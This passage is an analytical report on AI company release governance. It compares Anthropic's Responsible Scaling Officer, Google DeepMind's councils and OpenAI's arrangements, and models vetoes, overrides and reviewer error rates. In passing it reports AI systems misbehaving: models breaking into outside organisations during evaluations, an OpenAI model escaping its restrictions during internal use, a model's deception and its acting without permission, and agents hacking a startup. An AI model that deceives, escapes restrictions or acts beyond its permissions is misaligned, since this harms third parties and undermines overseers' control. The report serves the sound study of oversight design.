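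### An illustration: how much a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers' mistakes may be partly correlated, and a simple formula covers such cases. In an invented example, two reviewers examine every release, and either can stop it. Each misses 20% of the unsafe releases. An unsafe release goes out only if both miss it, and how often that happens depends on how strongly their mistakes are correlated.

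Let *p* be the share of unsafe releases that each reviewer misses, and *r* the correlation between their mistakes. A correlation of 0 means that the mistakes are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that the reviewers always miss the same releases. The share that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the share of cases both reviewers would miss if their mistakes were unrelated, and the second adds the effect of shared blind spots. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each reviewer's record has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of the two records is the share of cases both miss minus *p*². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, and rearranging that equation gives the formula. With *p* = 0.2, the first term is 0.04 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16.

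| Correlation of mistakes | Calculation | Unsafe releases that both miss | Of 20 that the first reviewer misses, the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.04 + 0 × 0.16 | 4% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 12% | 8 |
| 1 (identical) | 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 | 20% | 0 |

A second reviewer halfway along the scale is only half as useful as an independent one. Reviewers can make correlated mistakes if they read the same test results, learned the same methods or want the same launch to succeed. OpenAI's user trial in April 2025 had this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped cause the fault.

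The same calculation can help a company choose between adding an expert insider and adding a less expert outsider. Suppose its current insider misses 20% of unsafe releases. If it adds a second insider who also misses 20%, and the two insiders' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of unsafe releases will get past both. If it instead adds an outsider who misses 40% but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first insider's, 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, will get past both. The outsider is the better choice here despite missing twice as many unsafe releases, and would be at any miss rate below 60%.

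A company could estimate how strongly its reviewers' misses are correlated by planting known faults in test versions of a model and recording who finds them, but reviewers may do better on planted faults than on faults nobody has imagined. Adding a second reviewer with stop authority also causes more unnecessary delays. If two reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of safe releases, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will object to 19% of safe releases.

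## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: a named officer and a council

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together approve decisions about dangerous models. On paper, the officer has more power than a member of OpenAI's advisory group, but since February 2026 the officer has had no firm rule about when the company must stop. Google DeepMind gives a similar task to councils of senior staff.

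### What the Responsible Scaling Officer approves

Anthropic created the office in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It rewrote the policy completely as version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and has amended it several times since. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on the company's risk assessments. She also reviews major contracts, monitors whether the policy has enough resources, and decides how to interpret it. When outsiders accused OpenAI of breaking an ambiguous rule on internal use, OpenAI had no named official to settle what the rule meant, as the officer would at Anthropic.

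Much of her work concerns the *Risk Report*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's specialists assess the dangers of its public models and of some internal ones, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans.

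The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust rank above them. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of the company's directors.

| Matter | Chief executive and officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report and the plans that follow | Approve | Hears afterwards | Hears afterwards |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Approve | Must also approve | Must also approve |
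| Change to the policy | Propose | Approves | Gives its view |
| Choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Not specified | Gives its view | Must approve |

The second row covers what Anthropic calls *marginal risk analysis*. The company might conclude that AI models across the industry make a large biological attack much more likely, but that its own new model adds little because rivals already sell similar ones. The argument may be correct, but every company could make it at once. Anthropic therefore requires the board and the trust to consent before it goes ahead mainly on that basis. This is a stricter check than OpenAI's, where a release goes ahead unless the board's committee intervenes. But the policy does not assign anyone outside management to judge whether the comparison played "a major role" in the decision.

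The policy also leaves open what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. If both have to approve, the officer has a veto. The blogger thezvi reads the text this way in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and lists "veto points" for executives, the board and the trust. But the policy does not specify who appoints the officer or protect the officer from dismissal. A chief executive who can replace the officer could get the second approval from the successor.

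Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but it promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. For a model that only its staff use, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, so employees may have used the model for weeks by then. The officer's general duty to approve deployments could fill this gap, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covering August, has a section on a review process before internal deployment.

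### How staff can report a breach

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from May 2025, employees could anonymously notify the officer if they thought the company had broken the policy. Reporting to the officer was awkward if the employee objected to a decision the officer had made. The current version offers more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director.

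Anthropic promises to investigate each report, protect the person who made it and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. Anthropic (2026) also introduced a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation.

At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The firm reviews only procedure, so it could confirm that both executives approved a model without assessing whether they should have.

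### An officer who also leads research

The policy does not name the Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, replacing Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer. Kaplan apparently still held it in early 2026, because thezvi's list of who can veto big advances in capability under version 3.0 has "CSO" where the policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic could have appointed someone else since then without changing the policy.

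If Kaplan remains in the post, the person who approves the company's riskiest research is also one of the leaders of that research. The EU code, which Anthropic signed, calls for at least one monitoring executive who does not run core development. A chief science officer would be a poor fit for that role, but Anthropic may still comply with the code because another executive could do the monitoring. Anthropic says it deals with legal requirements in separate documents where they differ from its policy.

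Anthropic's policy does not explain why a research leader may hold the office, but there are reasonable arguments for it. Under the American bank supervisors' 2011 guidance, anyone who challenges a model should have incentives, competence and influence. Kaplan is a physicist who helped discover how language models improve with size, so few people are better able to tell a convincing test from a weak one. As a co-founder, he can also contradict the chief executive with less fear for his career than a recently hired compliance manager would have.

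The officer has an incentive to approve training runs, because refusing one may delay work that he planned and that his own staff have spent months preparing. He may also share their confidence in the model's safety. A second executive from outside research could be more independent, but the policy requires only one other approval, from the chief executive, who is responsible for revenue.

### The end of the pledge to pause

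Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, created the officer's post and a rule for using it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 2 kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but allowed temporary measures if Anthropic could not introduce the required ones immediately.

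Under those rules the officer had to determine whether the model had crossed a threshold, for example by giving serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and whether the safeguards for that threshold were in place. If the model had crossed the threshold and the safeguards were not in place, the company had to act.

Version 3.0 dropped the pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This roughly means a model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost or that would double the pace of AI progress.

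In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

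Neither commitment covers a close race in which some rivals are careless, though this may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. In April 2026 it amended its policy to make clear that it can pause whenever it thinks fit, which it could do without a policy.

Kaplan defended the change, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against a delay of a few weeks to repair a safeguard, because the company would lose much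 less of its lead.

Measuring whether a model had crossed a threshold had also become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the test is imprecise, an officer applying a precise rule could stop the release of a model that is below the threshold. But a company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold also has less reason to be confident that the model is safe.

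Losing the rule weakens the officer, even though she still has to approve the model. Suppose the safety reviewer from the earlier example now holds the office, and on the Thursday before a launch she finds that the filters against misuse are inadequate. Under version 2.2, she could tell the chief executive that the company's own policy forbade the release, and he would have to show that she had misread the tests or ask the board to change the policy. Under version 3.4, she can only argue that the benefits do not justify the risk. If he disagrees, nothing in the policy settles the question.

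A written rule also lets other people check the officer's decisions. If the policy forbids a launch without a given safeguard, an employee who sees such a launch go ahead can report a breach. An employee who thinks the officer judged badly has no violation to report if the policy requires only sound judgement. The officer can also refuse more easily under pressure when approving would break a written rule.

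The company can drop such a rule. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, so the people a pledge is supposed to bind can ask the board to remove it, and in February 2026 the board agreed to do so. Laws such as California's SB 53 could make a company's promises harder to abandon, but they apply to the framework it publishes to comply with the law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the requirement that the officer approve internal models comes from a voluntary document.

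### Anthropic's delays in 2026

Anthropic held back several models and training runs in 2026, though no rule clearly required it to. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its lead.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On 31 August it reported that, in response, it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives rewards.

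Anthropic also delayed work on its next generation of models, moving the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards laws he wants Congress to pass. In a passage from the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models. He denies that any incident or suspected incident prompted the delay.

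Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, to support the decision, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens already moved, and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that smaller research projects continued. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards and limited internal use of another during testing.

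Amodei also announced a 14-day wait, which is narrower than a ban on internal use. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait that long before using it for research on making later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which each model helps build a stronger one before anyone has examined it properly.

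Anthropic must decide which work qualifies for the exemption, and this is difficult. If an engineer asks the new model to find errors in the training code, the repairs may make the next model both safer and more capable. A model working on an exempt security project could still escape its restrictions on the first day, as OpenAI's model did during limited internal use.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify the training delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the run begin. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January, and it decides for itself what counts as satisfactory. But the blog post contains some evidence that the delay was real. In its stock market filing of 26 October, Anthropic had told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month, and false statements in such a filing carry legal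 risk.

Amodei attributes the decision to "we", as OpenAI did for its pauses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officer refused to approve the training run or agreed with the chief executive's plan. Amodei still rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

He proposes legislation that would let regulators block a release, a training run or an internal deployment, so that the public would not have to rely on his company's restraint. The final decision in a dispute would pass to someone who owns no shares in Anthropic. The legislation would also require a wait, starting at 60 to 90 days, before a new model helps to build its successor.

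### Outside evaluators with a desk

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Six people from METR had started work by 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

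METR may publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. According to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR also keeps the embedded team separate from its other researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

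Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, and concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have more power because they work for a supervisor who can issue orders, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. If METR's staff think a model is too dangerous to release, they can tell their colleagues at Anthropic and later the public, but they cannot hold the launch. The evaluators help the Responsible Scaling Officer mainly as witnesses, since a chief executive may be slower to overrule her if six outsiders saw the same test results and are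 free to write about them.

Their independence also has limits, since Anthropic chooses its evaluators. According to CNA, Reuters reported before the terms became public that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but thinks neither company has given them the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. The exclusion of model design may matter most, because a reviewer who does not know how a model works internally may have trouble judging whether the company can monitor the model's reasoning.

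### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind spreads the second-line role across several groups. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection, and sets alert thresholds below them. Under the February 2025 version, when a model reached an alert threshold, the company drew up a response plan that one or more councils had to review and approve.

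The framework named three councils as examples. The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from very capable systems and periodically reviews how the company applies the framework. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, products and partnerships more broadly. The Trust & Safety Compliance Council belongs to Google as a whole, so some of its members presumably work outside the laboratory that built the model.

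In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (April 2025), Google DeepMind said that its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president of responsibility, Helen King, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Google DeepMind did not list the councils' other members there. Ibrahim and King were not research leaders, but Legg's position raises much the same question as Kaplan's.

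Google DeepMind describes the councils' power inconsistently. In the April account, the Responsibility and Safety Council was "advising and partnering with" research and product teams. In the framework, the councils have the power of approval, and a model that has reached a critical capability level may go on general release only after the appropriate body finds its safety case adequate. The councils' role may therefore be only advisory for everyday projects.

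In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Smaller internal trials can start without a review. The framework gave the councils at least some authority to stop a release, but it did not specify whether Google's chief executive could overrule a council, how its members vote, or which council prevails if two disagree. It is therefore unclear whether the councils have a veto.

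### One officer or several members

An officer is easier to hold responsible than a council. If a model approved by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer causes a disaster, directors know whom to question, and the officer knows this when signing the approval. Council members can each say that they relied on a colleague who understood the subject better. At Credit Suisse, the committee's discussion of Archegos left its members with the impression that somebody had the risk under control.

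A single officer can also act faster than a council. She can interrupt a training run on a Sunday night, while a council must first gather enough members who have read the results. Anthropic's policy mentions no deputy, though, and an officer who is ill or on a long flight cannot intervene. A slow council delays the launch if a release requires its approval, but if it can only object, the release goes ahead in the meantime.

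When one officer decides, a chief executive who wants a launch has to persuade or replace only that person, who may also own shares in the company. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, and the company warned investors beforehand that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A council is harder to persuade in private, and its members can support one another. But if most of them work for the same executive, he may not need to persuade each of them, because they already know what he wants.

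The number of people deciding also affects how often they make mistakes, and the voting rule makes a large difference. In a hypothetical example, each person independently recognises 70% of unsafe models and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones.

| Who can stop a release | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of five council members | 99.8% | 41% |
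| Any three of five | 84% | 0.9% |
| All five together | 17% | 0.001% |

A council that decides by majority does better than the officer on both counts. If it stopped a release only when every member objected, it would let through most of the unsafe models, even though each member judges as well as the officer. Real members read the same reports and listen to one another, so their mistakes overlap and a majority's advantage shrinks. Asking each member for a written opinion before the meeting would preserve some of that advantage and record who objected.

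## What authority to stop a release has to include

An officer or council with the power to stop a release needs rules for using it. The rules should specify who may stop a model, what triggers a stop, which activities it covers, and whether a model may proceed if the reviewer does not respond. If someone senior can override the stop, the rules need to identify that person and who is told about the override. They should also cover how the company protects the reviewer's pay and job, and what allows work to restart. In the table, "unknown" marks a point that the published rules and accounts leave open.

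| Case | Who may stop | Trigger | What they can stop | Silence means | Who may override | Who hears of an override | Protection | What permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank chief risk officer (British and EU guidance) | The officer, if the bank grants a veto | The bank decides | Decisions below board level | Unknown | Whoever hears the appeal | Unknown | Board approves pay and removal (Britain) | Unknown |
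| Bank model validators (2011 guidance) | Risk-control staff | Serious fault in a model | Use of the model | Wait, with temporary exceptions | Unknown | Unknown | Pay should support criticism; dismissal unknown | Repair of the fault |
| Campos and colleagues' framework | Senior managers | Safeguards too weak for the risk threshold | Training, release | Wait, once a model reaches the threshold | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Safeguards at the required level |
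| EU code | The company; no named person | No finding that risks are acceptable | Training, internal use, release, continued service | Wait | Unknown | Unknown | No specific rule | A finding that risks are acceptable |
| OpenAI: advisory group | Chief executive; the group only advises | High or Critical ability without adequate safeguards | Release, some internal use; training at Critical | Go, if the chief executive approves | Chief executive | Staff and board committee, if they ask | Unknown; chief executive renews yearly terms | Safeguards the chief executive finds adequate |
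| OpenAI: board committee | The committee | Any safety concern | Release; training unknown | Go | No executive | Not applicable | Members are not OpenAI employees | An answer to the concern |
| OpenAI: research alerts | Safety, security and research teams | Likely breach of a critical security boundary | Training and tests with tools | Stop after 30 minutes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
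| Anthropic | Officer or chief executive, if both must approve | Mostly their judgement | Development, deployment | Wait, apparently | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | One or more councils | Critical capability level | Release, some large-scale internal use | Wait | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | An adequate safety case |
| Meta's app reviews | A human assessor, for cases that reach one | New or complex risk | App updates | Go, once the team confirms it meets the requirements | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
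| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board | The board | Review of each new model | Public release | Wait on paper; Microsoft went ahead in India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Schuett's proposal is not included because he does not specify who may stop a release. The companies' largest gaps concern overrides and protection for the reviewer. They have published a fair amount about how they assess a model, but much less about what happens when two senior people disagree about it.

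### Triggers, protection and restarts

The trigger for stopping a release can be a test result or somebody's opinion of that result. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to commit under oath to holding back any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. According to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026), OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, answered that the company would not launch models it did not consider safe. That answer leaves OpenAI free to launch a model that fails a test if it considers the model safe for other reasons.

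OpenAI's first framework was closer to what Menin wanted. Only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards could be released, and only those at "high" or below could be developed further, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). A fixed score makes it easier for a reviewer to object, but it covers only the risks the company thought to measure. A biological weapons score would not have stopped the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o. A reviewer therefore also needs some authority to stop a release for a reason nobody foresaw, as OpenAI's board committee can.

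If a company does not publish what triggers a decision to stop a release, outsiders cannot tell which result led to it. Saachi Jain attributed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra to its deception and its habit of acting without permission. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The two accounts are compatible, but neither gives a threshold that the next model must meet.

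The reviewer's protection depends partly on who manages her. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and Jain became his interim replacement. The safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development, product design and launches. He may well be right, but it also means that the head of safety's manager is responsible for research. If Jain wanted to stop a research project, she might have to oppose the person who judges her work.

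Dismissal is the more obvious threat. Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, recalls a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer told the council that she had no part in the decision and did not know the reason for it, and pointed to OpenAI's "strong internal policies" against retaliation. Such policies help less when the company can give another reason for the dismissal, and sometimes that reason will be valid, such as a leak of confidential data. If the board had to approve a safety lead's dismissal, as at British banks, people she had not opposed would judge the reason.

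It is safer to restart work when a condition is met than on a set date. During the August slowdown, Glaese said that staff would have to wait until their training runs met the stricter requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. To be useful, the condition must also be one the company could fail to meet. Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), but deciding whether training should begin in January also requires a count of the serious vulnerabilities that remain and a limit on how many are acceptable.

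### For and against a veto

A safety lead who can only advise tends to be overruled on the launches where her advice matters most. A model that writes software far better than its competitors will sell well, and the same skill may help it break into networks. The chief executive therefore has most to lose from a delay when the model is most dangerous. He may follow her advice on a dozen minor updates, when he loses little by doing so, and reject it on the one release that could do serious harm. A veto would let her stop that release without his agreement.

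Competition also affects the rules themselves, and was one reason Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios they feared their leaders would put profits before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. But both companies held back models in 2026, when no safety officer is known to have forced them to. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Supporters of a veto can reply that a company should not have to rely on its chief executive's caution, because the next chief executive may be less cautious.

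A veto can also work even if no one uses it, as may be the case at banks. A head of product who needs the safety lead's consent to a release has a reason to ask her months ahead which tests she will want to see.

One objection to a veto is that it may make the product team careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team finds 80% of unsafe releases by itself and the safety lead finds 70% of those it misses. Then 6% of unsafe releases (0.2 × 0.3) get through. If the team relies on her and its own rate falls to 50%, 15% get through. If its rate falls below about 33%, more get through than with a diligent team and no safety lead. A reviewer who only advises could also make the team careless, though probably less so, because nobody expects an adviser to catch everything. The remedy is to keep the head of product responsible for harm even when the safety lead has raised no objection.

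False alarms are a more serious problem, because unsafe releases are probably a small minority. If ten of 200 releases are unsafe, and a safety lead objects to 70% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones, she stops seven unsafe models and 19 safe ones. Only 27% of her objections are justified, even though her judgement is fairly good. If each stop delays a launch by a week and costs $20 million, the 26 stops cost $520 million, or about $74 million for each unsafe release prevented.

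That price is worth paying if an unsafe release does more than $74 million of damage on average, which a wave of attacks on hospitals could easily do. But the company pays for the delay while most of the damage falls on others, so a chief executive could reasonably conclude that the stops are a bad bargain for the company. If mistaken stops last two days on average instead of seven, the price falls to about $21 million.

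Somebody has to be able to correct a safety lead who sets a standard no model could meet. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a way round their safeguards, and the company suspended both worldwide. According to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, Anthropic called the weakness minor and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new models. A head of product could make much the same argument against an internal veto.

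The remaining objection is the one behind Schuett's condition for lawyers and compliance staff: a person who approves releases begins to own their risks.

### Approving and halting

A company can give the power to approve a release and the power to halt one to different people. Whoever approves a model accepts its risks and decides that it should go out, while whoever halts it decides only that it may not go out yet. A safety lead who can halt a release but not approve one can still belong to the second line, because the decision to take the risk remains with somebody else.

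The release gate could require two documents. In one, the head of product states that he accepts the remaining risks and wants to launch. In the other, the safety lead states that she has finished her review, lists her unresolved concerns and says whether she is placing a hold, but she does not accept the risks. The company cannot release the model without both documents, so it must wait if she has not answered.

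People may lose sight of the distinction in daily use. If she reviews 40 releases a year and holds two, her colleagues will probably treat the other 38 as approved, and after an accident the head of product will point out that she had let the model through. But investigators would ask her whether she did the review properly and reported what she found, and they would ask him why he accepted the risks she had listed.

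The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, but its director, Henry de Zoete, told a House of Commons committee on 13 October 2026 that it does not certify them or say yes or no to any of them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), he conceded that AISI cannot stop a company from publishing a model that the institute considers dangerous. Parliament could give the institute the power to halt releases without asking it to certify models.

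On this reading, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is not a pure second-line role, because the officer approves deployments and so shares responsibility for them. Anthropic would need someone else to challenge those approvals. OpenAI's rule for research alerts is closer to a power to halt. It covers reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff who pause a run under this rule do not have to certify the runs they leave alone. But the research team helps decide whether an alarm is false, so the rule does not give the second line an independent power to halt.

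Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, divides the work similarly for companies that use AI agents. Managers define what the agent may do and where a person must decide. The second line sets the thresholds and triggers for intervention and specifies what evidence staff must keep. Serine, a co-founder of KLA Digital, offers no data on whether this works better. But writing the triggers in advance would at least mean the safety lead doesn't have to justify her authority during a dispute.

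### A stop that needs a written override

Stop authority with a reported override falls between advice and a veto. The safety lead's hold blocks the release until she lifts it or the chief executive overrules her in writing and reports this to the board. A mistaken hold then lasts a day or two instead of weeks, and a chief executive who overrules a hold takes responsibility for the launch by name.

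Whether the safety lead can stop a release or only advise against it depends partly on how overrides work. The chief executive should have to sign any override personally, so that he cannot delegate the decision to the head of product whose launch is on hold. The board should also receive the objection in the safety lead's own words.

The most important detail is when the board learns of an override. If it learns after the launch, it can only criticise a decision that already affects customers. An override should therefore take effect only after a fixed interval, say 24 hours, during which the board or its safety committee can intervene. The safety lead should also have to state what would lead her to lift the hold, and retest a repair promptly. Otherwise she could block a release indefinitely by never finishing the review.

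The chief executive may sign every override, but the board could at least count them. If he has overruled nine holds out of ten, either the safety lead is objecting to safe models or the chief executive is ignoring good objections, and the directors can look at what those nine models did after release to judge which. Internal auditors could also check the procedure. Serine wants them to test whether an escalation route worked under time pressure and whether the reviewer knew enough to challenge the system.

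A harder problem is that requiring a written override may shift the pressure earlier. A chief executive who dislikes leaving a record will try to privately persuade the safety lead not to place the hold at all. The risk managers at Credit Suisse gave way before anyone had to overrule them. The safety lead's pay and job therefore need the same protection as they would with a veto, and a safety lead who withdraws a hold should record why.

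This design seems better than a veto for a model that the company runs on its own computers, because the company can withdraw the model after a bad override. But the chief executive should need the board's consent to override a hold on publishing a model's weights. This would in effect give the safety role a veto, subject to appeal to the board.

### An illustration: one release under three designs

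In this invented example, a company has announced that it will release its new model at 10 a.m. on Monday, when a large customer's contract begins. Its rules allow no more than 2% of dangerous requests to get past the filters. On Thursday, 12 of 1,000 get past, or 1.2%. At 4 p.m. on Friday, an outside tester sends a late result showing that a new way of wording requests gets past the filters in 18 of 300 attempts, or 6%.

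The head of product argues that the limit applies to the standard test and that specialists needed two weeks to find the trick. The safety lead answers that anyone can copy the trick once it is public. Engineers can repair the filter by Tuesday evening and retest it on Wednesday morning.

| Day | Advice only | Stop with reported override | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | Model passes; no objection | Model passes; no objection | Model passes; no objection |
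| Friday | Safety lead sends a memo; head of product keeps the date | Safety lead places a hold; the release system locks the model | Safety lead refuses the release |
| Saturday | Repair begins; chief executive has not heard of the dispute | Repair begins; head of product asks for an override | Repair begins; head of product appeals to the board |
| Sunday | Nobody answers the memo | Chief executive has until 10 a.m. to sign, because the board needs 24 hours' notice | Directors cannot meet before Tuesday |
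| Monday | Launch at 10 a.m. | Launch at 10 a.m. if he signed and the board did not intervene; otherwise no launch | No launch |
| Tuesday | Users share the trick online | The same if the model is out; otherwise engineers finish the repair | Board upholds the refusal |
| Wednesday | Repaired filter passes the retest and goes live | Repaired filter passes; any remaining hold ends | Repaired filter passes; launch |

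If the safety lead is right but can only advise, the public is exposed to the fault for two days, and the chief executive may first learn of her memo from a journalist. The veto prevents this but delays the release by two days. Under the middle design, the outcome depends on the chief executive, but he has to read the objection and decide before the launch.

Now suppose she is wrong. Specialists look at the 18 answers on Saturday and find that they sound alarming but contain nothing useful to a criminal. If she accepts this, she withdraws her objection and the model is released on time under all three designs. If she does not, the chief executive can override her on Sunday morning and still launch on Monday. Under the veto, however, the launch waits at least until the directors meet on Tuesday, even though she is the only person who still thinks the model is dangerous.

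The three designs lead to different outcomes only when the disagreement lasts until the deadline. The notice period has a drawback. If the late result had arrived at 9 a.m. on Monday, even a chief executive who was certain the model was safe would have had to postpone the launch by a day.

### Where an internal stop ends

A company that has published a model's weights cannot stop every copy of it. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked Meta and Microsoft whether they could recall a model that turned out to be unsafe. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee*, Meta's Rob Sherman talked about precautions before release and the duties of whoever deploys the model, and Microsoft's Owen Larter did not answer. Sherman's emphasis on precautions was sensible for a company that publishes weights, because it cannot recall the model later.

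A company may also lack full control over a model whose weights it has kept secret, because other firms can host it for their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commons committee this in October 2026, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. The committee had asked what they would do if the intelligence services or AISI warned them about a dangerous model. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI could halt the training or deployment of a model it controlled, or decide not to release it, but that it does not always control a model that others make available. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the company would withdraw a model if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous, but he too said that switching a model off depends on who provides it.

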